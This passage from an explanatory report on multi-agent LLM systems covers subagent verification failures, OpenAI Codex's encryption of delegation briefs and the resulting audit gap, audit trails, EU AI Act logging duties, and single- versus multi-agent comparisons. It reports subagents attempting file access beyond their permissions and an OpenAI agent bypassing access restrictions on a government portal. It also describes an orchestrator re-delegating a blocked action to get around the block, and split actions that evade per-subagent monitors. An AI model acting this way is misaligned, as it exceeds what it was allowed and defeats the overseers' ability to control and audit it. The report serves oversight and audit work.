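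Later work finds similar problems with newer models. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is almost true by definition, because a check that approves a wrong answer is an incorrect check. The successful traces are perhaps more surprising, since up to half of them also contained one. (The paper's overall failure rates are identical to MAST's, so they are probably not an independent measurement.)

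*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that resembles a bad subagent return. Agents worked in sequence on a forecasting question, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The case shows how a weak finding can look stronger after several agents pass it on, though a single case can't show how common this is.

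An orchestrator can check an answer without knowing how the subagent found it, for example by looking up the year in the town archive or running tests on code. Xiong and colleagues score their benchmark this way, verifying "the result, not the method", so that an unusual but correct solution still passes. When an answer is easy to check, checking it is often better than reviewing the method, because a careful search can still end in a wrong answer if the archive itself is wrong.

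Some answers can't be checked by opening a cited page. If a subagent returns "no source disputes the date", no single page can confirm it. "I found no security problems" could follow a thorough review or a quick look at one file. For answers like these, the subagent should also report what it searched, which results it skipped, what it could not open and where it stopped.

A subagent may break the rules and still return a correct answer. Xiong and colleagues counted how often subagents tried to open files outside their permissions. Subagents averaged 0.48 attempts each with GPT-5.5 as the orchestrator and 5.78 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two orchestrators' overall scores were only 4.6 points apart. The harness blocked these attempts, but a check of the finished answers would not have revealed them.

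Finally, the orchestrator has to act on what it receives. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) notes that an agent may repeat an operation even though the hand-off correctly recorded it as complete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with private information, and the verification failures it lists include accepting another agent's agreement without checking it and detecting a problem without acting on it. An orchestrator makes the second mistake if it reads about both the archive and the newspaper, then reports 1911 without mentioning the conflict.

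## OpenAI Codex and delegation messages that developers cannot read

When a subagent does something wrong, a natural first step is to read its brief, the message that started it, to see whether the orchestrator gave the wrong instructions or the subagent misread sensible ones. In June 2026, OpenAI changed its coding agent Codex so that developers using the newer of its two subagent systems can no longer read the brief, though they can still read most of the subagent's trajectory. This differs from ordinary context isolation, which hides the trajectory from the orchestrator but usually lets the developer read it in the trace.

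### Where the encryption happens

Codex's command-line program runs on the developer's computer, where it edits files, runs commands and saves a history of each session. The models run on OpenAI's servers, and the program reaches them through the Responses API.

On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change into Codex's public code under the title "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". It applies to three tools in the newer subagent system, MultiAgentV2. The orchestrator uses `spawn_agent` to create a subagent with a brief, `send_message` to write to an existing agent, and `followup_task` to give one more work. Daniel Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) and *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), both blog articles, describe what now happens when an orchestrator delegates:

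1. The orchestrator's model, running on OpenAI's servers, writes a call to `spawn_agent` that contains the brief.
2. The Responses API encrypts the brief before sending the call to the developer's computer.
3. Codex saves the encrypted text in the local history and leaves the field for readable text empty.
4. Codex starts the subagent and sends the encrypted text back to the API.
5. OpenAI's servers decrypt it, and the subagent's model reads it as ordinary text.

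The program on the developer's computer cannot decrypt the message, so having the program's source code doesn't help the developer read it. Before the change, a brief in the local log might read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," but the same field now contains ciphertext. The local history still shows the subagent's tool calls, commands and code changes, and the result it returned.

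| Material | Orchestrator | Developer | OpenAI's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Wrote it | Encrypted | Readable during processing |
| Subagent's tool calls and results | Not in its context | Readable | Readable during processing |
| Subagent's reasoning | Not in its context | Encrypted | Readable during processing |
| Return | Readable | Readable | Readable during processing |

Codex already kept some material from developers. It receives the models' reasoning in encrypted form, along with an encrypted summary of the earlier conversation when the context limit approaches. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that a brief is different because it directs another agent to act. Hidden reasoning can also lead to a harmful action, but developers can read the resulting command. If the brief is hidden, they can only infer the instruction from what the subagent does.

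### Affected models and versions

Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) dates the first release with encryption, version 0.138.0, to 8 June. Encryption then affected only developers who had turned on MultiAgentV2, since the older MultiAgentV1 still sent readable briefs. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made MultiAgentV2 compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family. Luna, the smallest, stayed on the older system. According to Vaughan, the choice of model determined whether Codex encrypted the brief, so a developer who wanted Sol or Terra could not simply switch encryption off.

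Accounts of GPT-5.5 conflict, but it most likely required encryption for some time before mid-July and then stopped requiring it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the off switch did not work for GPT-5.5 for a while, but that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to readable messages. The article describes Sol and Terra as already affected, so it probably dates from mid-July or later. On 27 July, Vaughan also named only Sol and Terra. The French article *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées* still lists GPT-5.5 as affected, but it calls Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.5, so it has probably confused the two families.

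By late November 2026, OpenAI had documented encrypted messages between agents in the Responses API itself. Its guide to the API's multi-agent feature, which is still in beta, offers no setting to make them readable. According to the guide, the feature works with the whole GPT-5.6 family and three newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-5.6 family includes Luna, so developers who use the feature can't get readable briefs by choosing that model. The guide doesn't cover the Codex program, where Luna may still use the older system.

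In the guide's examples, a developer can still read the subagent's name, the sender and recipient of each message, and the identifiers that link a call to its result. The developer can also read `fork_turns`, the setting that controls how much of the orchestrator's history the subagent receives. If it is set to "all", the developer knows that the subagent had the earlier conversation.

Messages from a subagent to the orchestrator are also encrypted. The subagent's ordinary text output, which should include its final answer, still reaches the developer's program in readable form. But a message it sends the orchestrator partway through a task may have no readable copy. The API doesn't provide summaries of the models' reasoning when the multi-agent feature is on, so a developer can't use those to guess what a brief contained.

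### The request for a readable copy

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported the change as a fault on 13 June in *Regression* (2026), an issue in Codex's public repository. He wrote in its full title that encrypted messages "remove readable task audit trail".

Vaughan illustrates the complaint with a user who asks Codex to rebuild a program's login system and update its tests. The orchestrator starts three subagents, and one of them breaks the tests. The orchestrator may have told it to update the tests for the new login method, or to rewrite all of them. The developer would look for the fault in the subagent's work in the first case, and in the orchestrator's instructions in the second. The subagent's actions may hint at which instructions it received, but they can't prove it, because a subagent that misreads good instructions can act just as it would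 have under bad ones.

Researchers also need readable briefs. Srivastava and colleagues had to read the orchestrators' briefs to count hand-off losses, and Stojanovska and colleagues had to read them to spot the ones that changed the question. If briefs were encrypted, outside researchers could still tell that delegation had failed, but they would often have to guess why.

The Decoder reports that some subagents could not receive their tasks because decryption failed, sometimes even when the orchestrator and subagent used the same model.

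Remizov proposes keeping the encrypted message and saving a readable copy beside it in the local history. His version of Codex has three settings. The first keeps OpenAI's encryption, the second adds a readable copy of up to 8 KiB, and the third sends everything as readable text. Under the second setting, the subagent would still receive only the encrypted message. The 8 KiB limit fits roughly 2,000 tokens of English, ten times the length of the brief in the earlier token calculation.

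If the proposal is implemented only in the program on the developer's computer, the readable copy might not match the encrypted message. That program can't decrypt the message, so the orchestrator's model would have to write the copy separately. The model could shorten or reword it, and the program couldn't compare the two. OpenAI could avoid this by having its servers copy the message before encrypting it.

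In the meantime, Vaughan suggests that developers use Luna in Codex, run Remizov's version, or tell the orchestrator to write each brief to a file before delegating. The last option depends on the model following the instruction, and the file has the same weakness as Remizov's copy. Codex can also log every delegation automatically, but the log would contain only the encrypted text. According to Vaughan, Remizov's issue was still open on 27 July, and OpenAI had not officially replied to it.

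### Possible reasons for the encryption

OpenAI has not published a reason for encrypting the delegation messages. *Codex Is Still Open Source* notes that the code change came without one, and OpenAI's later guide describes the encryption without saying why it was added. All the explanations in circulation are conjectures by people outside OpenAI.

The most common conjecture is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The Decoder points out that messages between agents would be valuable for this. Research supports the idea, since Ruan and colleagues improved a small orchestrator by training it to imitate another model's trajectories. Preventing distillation would explain why OpenAI hides the briefs from its own customers, though a competitor could still learn from the subagents' readable tool calls and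 returns.

The Decoder also considers privacy as a possible reason for the encryption. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate material so that a customer's program can send it back with the next request and OpenAI doesn't have to store it in readable form. This may explain why encrypted text passes through the developer's computer, but not why the developer can't read it. The program could send back a readable brief in the same way, and hiding the brief from the customer whose task it describes gives that customer no extra privacy.

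Vaughan thinks OpenAI probably wanted to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. Encrypting the instructions on their way to the subagent would not prevent that by itself, because the subagent's model reads the decrypted text and could repeat it. *Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions message integrity as another possible reason, but a digital signature would let OpenAI's servers detect a changed message while leaving it readable.

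The encryption protects what the models write to one another during a task. The guide prints the fixed instructions that the API gives to orchestrators and subagents, so OpenAI is evidently not trying to hide everything about how its agents work together.

### Tracing an action to the person who authorised it

Suppose a Codex subagent deletes a database table, and an investigator wants to know who authorised this. There are at least four possibilities:

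- The user asked for the deletion.
- The user asked for a general clean-up, and the orchestrator told the subagent to delete the table.
- The orchestrator told the subagent to leave the table alone, and the subagent deleted it anyway.
- The subagent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file.

An investigator could confirm the first possibility from the user's request and might detect the fourth from the subagent's tool results, but would need the brief to tell the second from the third with any certainty. Without the brief, the investigator can still establish what the user asked for and what the subagent did, but not which agent turned a clean-up into a deletion.

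Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* lists the records an investigator needs: the agent's identity and owner, its permissions at the time, the decision that allowed the action, and the material the agent read beforehand, including messages from other agents. The article recommends that separate software make and record the authorisation decision, so that the record doesn't depend on a model's account.

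A brief can also contain a false claim about authority, such as that the user has approved deleting old tables. A subagent that believes the claim has accepted another agent's agreement without checking it, which is one of the failures listed in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, the study of agents with private information. An investigator could use an independent approval record to show that the user never gave permission, but would still need the brief to show that the orchestrator had claimed otherwise.

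Codex still gives the user some control over what subagents do. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for Codex, as of June, subagents inherit the limits on what the orchestrator may do, along with any changes the user made during the session. If the user has turned off approval requests, subagents can act without them too. When a subagent does ask for approval, the request shows which subagent it came from, and the user can open that subagent's session before answering. If the brief is encrypted, however, the user may have to approve a command without knowing what the orchestrator asked the subagent to do.

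If Codex can't ask a person, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error. The orchestrator might then brief another subagent to reach the same result a different way. Infosecurity Magazine warns against letting a blocked request quietly turn into an instruction to get around the block. Codex's log would show that a second delegation took place, but the instruction would be encrypted.

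### What an auditor can obtain

An outside auditor depends on the records that the developer or OpenAI can supply. The developer has the encrypted brief but no key. OpenAI can decrypt a message while its models process it, but its guide doesn't describe a way for developers to request a readable copy later or specify how long an old message can still be decrypted.

OpenAI may also have deleted its own records by the time a customer investigates an incident. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog article, gives the default retention period for OpenAI's API as 30 days, unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and read non-public files. Services Australia learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A customer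 who discovered an incident that late could not count on OpenAI still having the records.

The developer can store other parts of the record for longer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions to the developer's logging system. Enterprise and Edu customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. OpenAI does not include messages between agents in its examples of what Codex can export, and an encrypted message would still be unreadable after export.

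### Monitoring actions across several subagents

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is allowed. One subagent may have permission to read customer records and another to upload reports. If the orchestrator passes the records from the first to the second as a "report", a monitor that checks each subagent separately may find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the monitor has to connect the two trajectories and recognise that the "report" contains customer records.

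OpenAI's API identifies the agent that each item belongs to and the sender and recipient of each message, so a developer's monitor can put the actions of several subagents in order. It can also compare the data that one subagent read with the data that another uploaded. But the monitor can't read the orchestrator's instructions to the subagent that uploaded the data, which may be the best evidence of whether the upload was a mistake or part of a plan.

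OpenAI describes how it uses Codex logs to monitor its own staff's computers. When security software reports unusual activity, an AI triage agent examines the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and the network decisions. OpenAI says the logs help explain what the user and the agent intended. Considering several actions together is better than judging one command in isolation, but OpenAI doesn't describe how the triage agent handles subagents. For a delegated task, the brief is part of the agent's intent, and a customer who copied this approach couldn't read the brief. OpenAI's own monitors could in principle read it on OpenAI's servers, where the models already process it in readable form.

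### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some critics have argued that the encryption conflicts with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's main logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a coding tool is not high-risk just because it is an AI agent. The high-risk category covers certain safety-related uses of AI in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. If a company uses Codex to write recruitment software that ranks applicants with AI, the software may be high-risk, but this doesn't make Codex high-risk. If the company instead built a system in which an orchestrator and subagents did the ranking, that system could be high-risk.

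Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the system's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to keep these logs. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Both must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

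Article 12 does not explicitly require the logs to contain every message between agents. A log with encrypted briefs might therefore be enough if the other records show how a risk arose. The log would be harder to defend if nobody could explain a harmful decision without reading the brief. The company that built the recruitment system could not rely on OpenAI's default retention, because 30 days is much shorter than six months.

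The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026, the deadline Vaughan warned of, to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

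## Anthropic's advice to move subagents back into the main loop

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to delegate less often by moving some subagents' work into the main agent loop, where one agent does it and keeps the results in its own context. This design is simpler because, for that work, developers don't have to worry about hidden briefs or check what subagents return.

The advice only partly reverses Anthropic's earlier guidance. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems* had already warned that most teams don't need several agents. In April, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, but only for teams that had already decided to use several agents. Anthropic also still uses subagents in Research.

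### Which subagents to remove

Anthropic's Applied AI team found that companies had benefited from moving three kinds of component back into the main loop: routers, which pass each incoming request to a suitable agent; planners, which lay out the steps in advance; and domain subagents, which each handle one subject, such as returns or pricing. The team often sees proposals that combine all of these with separate branches for different groups of users and an orchestrator on top. It usually replies that one clear set of standing instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the same uses.

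Such designs often come from how a company divides its work. Each team builds an agent for its own product, and a central team adds an orchestrator. Anthropic cites Conway's law, the observation that organisations tend to build systems that mirror their own structure. Some companies ended up with hundreds of overlapping subagents that had no clear owner. At another, the many specialists behind a customer-service agent slowed replies and made their tone inconsistent.

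Customers' requests don't follow these divisions. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the example of a return that requires the order history, the current cart and the product catalogue. A returns subagent would need access to all three, or the orchestrator would have to switch subagents halfway through.

Anthropic still recommends subagents under any one of three conditions:

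- A growing context measurably lowers a single agent's performance.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its standing instructions conflict.

Shazal and Koen add an exception for a subject that already has its own specialised agent with separate legal requirements, such as a pharmacy service. They suggest letting that agent take over the conversation with the customer, because passing every exchange through the orchestrator makes the answers worse.

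*Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, from the developers of the coding-agent framework OpenHands, also argues for replacing several specialised agents with one strong one. It describes an agent as having at least a language model, a prompt and an action space, which is the set of actions the agent can take. Two subagents that run on the same model therefore differ only in their prompts and actions. A single agent with both prompts and both sets of actions could do either job, but it would do both in one context.

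### Instructions loaded on demand

Giving one agent every team's instructions at once would create a very long prompt. Anthropic's alternative is to store each set of instructions as a "skill", which the agent loads only when it needs it. For a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, this works as follows:

1. The standing instructions contain a short description of each skill.
2. The model recognises that the request is about a return and calls a tool to load the returns skill.
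3. The harness adds the skill's full text to the context as a tool result.
4. The model follows those instructions with the customer's earlier messages and cart already in its context.

With tool search, the agent likewise picks tools from short descriptions and only then loads their full definitions. Anthropic says such changes helped it shorten Claude Code's standing instructions by more than 80% for its more advanced models.

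Loading a skill takes an extra model call, so Shazal and Koen suggest keeping instructions in the prompt if they are relevant to at least a third of requests. Safety rules and important facts about the user, such as allergies, always belong there. If the harness can predict which skill the agent will need, for example from the page the customer came from, it can load that skill before the first call.

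A rough calculation shows how the threshold can be near one third. According to Shazal and Koen, reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price. Suppose a session has ten model calls, a context of about 20,000 tokens and a 2,000-token skill. Keeping the skill in the prompt costs as much as 200 full-price tokens per call, or 2,000 per session, even when the session doesn't need it. Loading it on demand costs 2,000 to reread the context in an extra call, 2,500 to cache the skill and 1,800 to read it nine more times, or 6,300 in total. Keeping the skill in the prompt is therefore cheaper if more than about 32% of sessions (2,000 / 6,300) use it. With a longer context, the extra call costs more and the threshold falls.

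Skills save much less context when the task is long. Suppose an agent has 5,000 tokens of general instructions and 20 skills, each with 2,000 tokens and a 50-token description. It needs one skill for each of two tasks, a short request that adds 5,000 tokens of tool results and the earlier search with 40 rounds of 3,000 tokens each.

| Design | Final context, short request | Final context, long search |
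|---|---|---|
| All skills in the prompt | 50,000 tokens | 165,000 tokens |
| Skills on demand | 13,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Skills on demand, five search subagents | | 16,500 tokens in the orchestrator |

Loading skills on demand cuts the context by 74% for the short request but by only 22% for the long search, because 120,000 tokens of search results remain. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that context accumulates the same way in coding. Its examples of side tasks for subagents include learning how an existing service handles logins and looking for a shared date-formatting function. A skill could tell the agent how to search for that function, but the files the agent opened would still be in its context.

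### Evidence from company deployments

Anthropic's October article takes its main comparison from Shazal and Koen. They wrote in September that across several companies, a single agent with skills "consistently" produced better results than either subagents or one prompt containing everything, often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic's article uses "frequently" instead of "consistently". Shazal and Koen's guide doesn't give the number of companies, the tasks, the models or the scores, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was or how often subagents did better.

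The October article gives one figure, from a customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. But companies that rebuild an agent may also improve its prompts and tools or switch to a newer model, and any of these changes could account for part of the speedup. The companies Anthropic's team advises may also have had more trouble with their subagents than most companies have.

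Shazal and Koen's own design keeps only one job in a separate context, where a second agent reads the conversation in the background and saves facts about the customer, such as a shoe size. They report 13% higher recall of these facts in an internal test, presumably compared with letting the main agent save them. In their tests, the main agent missed facts when it also had to decide what to remember. A separate context can therefore help even in a shopping conversation, at least when the second agent can read the conversation and the customer doesn't have to wait for it.

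### Testing a merged agent

Anthropic offers a migration kit that identifies subagents a company could move back into the main loop, evaluates the alternatives and verifies the best one. Developers can first try it on a mock system. Shazal and Koen give more detailed advice on testing such a change.

They recommend building test cases as snapshots. The developer constructs a conversation up to a particular point, adds a new user message and lets the agent continue. The test then grades the final state and the reply, but usually not the steps. Such tests are suitable for comparing a single agent with one that delegates to subagents, because the two will take different steps even when both succeed.

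Some test cases should involve two subjects at once. A shop manager might ask whether there is enough stock to cover demand after a 15% price cut. A good answer includes both the prepared price change and a stock projection. If each team tests only its own subagent, the pricing test could pass without anyone noticing that the stock projection is missing.

Merging the agents also removes a boundary that kept one team's changes from affecting another's. The pricing team's instructions now share a context with the checkout team's, so a new sentence about discounts could change how the agent handles payments. Anthropic uses the term "Frankenprompt" for a prompt to which every team has added its own rules. Shazal and Koen recommend one owner for the shared prompt and one for each skill. They advise running all the tests when the shared prompt changes. When a skill changes, they advise running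 its own tests and the tests of its boundaries with related skills. They also recommend repeating each test a few times and releasing changes to a small group of users first.

### Equal limits on thinking

Controlled studies can show whether a single agent does better because of its design or because of other changes. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and groups of agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They tested them on FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, which both require linking several facts. The four models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. None of the agents had tools.

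The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps, the agents for those steps shared the budget equally, and each passed a message to the next. In the parallel design, agents worked on separate subtasks at the same time. Both designs used another model call to combine the results. In the debate design, two agents answered independently and then criticised each other's answers. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

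| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though debate came within a point of it at the largest budgets. Parallel subtasks, the design closest to an orchestrator with isolated subagents, was still 2.7 points behind at 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on MuSiQue. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate, 45.5% as a single agent with a prompt that encouraged more analysis, and 41.9% as an ordinary single agent.

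The amounts of thinking often differed even though the limits were equal. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the sequential design. It still answered more questions correctly as a single agent, so extra thinking can't explain the single agent's lead.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that the agents write from it. The data processing inequality states that

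I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A summary of a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so a perfect reader of *C* would do at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*. Real models aren't perfect readers, and a short message may help them more than a long text that contains the same facts. The inequality also doesn't show that an orchestrator would do better without search subagents. Those subagents bring in facts from the web that were never in the orchestrator's context. In that case, the theorem only means that a perfect reader of the subagents' full trajectories would do at least as well as a perfect reader of their returns.

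The errors suggest that lost messages were only part of the problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential agents got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the sequential agents' reasoning but was lost before the final answer. In the other 101, they apparently never wrote it down. Tran and Kiela found that the sequential agents considered more people, places and other entities but strayed further from the question. The wider search sometimes helped, and the sequential agents correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong.

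To test when a group might do better, the researchers damaged the context in four ways, using Qwen3 and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential design was ahead at 70%. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it stayed ahead by a reduced margin when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Of the four changes, adding irrelevant sentences is the most like leaving old search results in the context, so the experiment gives only weak support for using subagents against context rot. But a long search can add far more irrelevant text than a few sentences.

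### Why other studies favour several agents

According to Tran and Kiela, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that with equal computation, the benefits of using agents were concentrated in weaker models and harder settings. As the underlying model improved, the benefits shrank or reversed. This agrees with Anthropic's argument that newer models need less structure around them, although the advantage of debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception.

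The task appears to matter even more. Hingel (2026), in *Single-Agent vs Multi-Agent AI*, a guide from a company that sells coding tools, cites a Google Research study, probably the same one. She says coordination improved performance by 81% on tasks that agents could work on in parallel, but lowered it by up to 70% on sequential ones. Each step in Tran and Kiela's questions usually depends on an earlier answer, so dividing the work helps little and creates more chances to lose track of the question. A shopping conversation has similar dependencies, since a change to the cart can affect the delivery date, the discount and the return rules.

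The studies also hold different things constant. Tran and Kiela limited only thinking tokens, and their questions involved no searches that could fill the context with results. Comparing only thinking tokens would leave out the rereading that subagents prevent in a long web search.

### Choosing a design for two tasks

Suppose a travel company wants to know when the buses in each of 12 cities began to accept contactless bank cards. Each city takes 10 retrieval rounds of 3,000 tokens, and no answer depends on another. The company also wants its booking software to store prices in cents instead of euros. This requires edits to six parts of the program, including the database, invoices and refund rules, and each part takes four rounds of 2,000 tokens. An agent must read the same 30,000 tokens of code before editing any of the parts.

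The table uses the earlier lengths for instructions, briefs and returns, along with Shazal and Koen's cache prices. The last row converts all input into the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same.

| | Searches, single agent | Searches, 12 subagents | Edits, single agent | Edits, six subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context | 365,000 | 32,000 | 83,000 | 45,200 |
| New text | 365,000 | 409,400 | 83,000 | 285,200 |
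| Total input | 22.4 million | 2.4 million | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Cost in full-price tokens | 2.66 million | 0.71 million | 0.24 million | 0.46 million |

Subagents are better for the searches because they cost about a quarter as much as a single agent, can run in parallel and keep every context short. Each could use up to 27 rounds instead of 10 before the whole system cost as much as the single agent. The orchestrator should copy the company's question into every brief, since Stojanovska and colleagues found that altered briefs could lead to wrong answers. A single agent that compacts its history is also worth trying on a few cities, because compaction narrowed the advantage of subagents in Anthropic's later tests.

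The single agent costs about half as much for the edits, because the subagents would each have to read the same code. It also avoids the more serious risk of inconsistent changes. If one subagent rounds half a cent up and another rounds it down, an invoice and its refund may differ by a cent even though each part passes its own tests. The single agent can load a skill with the company's billing rules, choose one rounding method and see that choice in its context as it edits the remaining parts.

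The company could still use a subagent to find every place where the software reads a price. That search might open hundreds of files, but the single agent making the edits needs only a list of file names and line numbers. Anthropic says Claude Code divides work in a similar way. In the booking software, the editing agent should open each listed line before changing it and run a test that compares an invoice with its refund.
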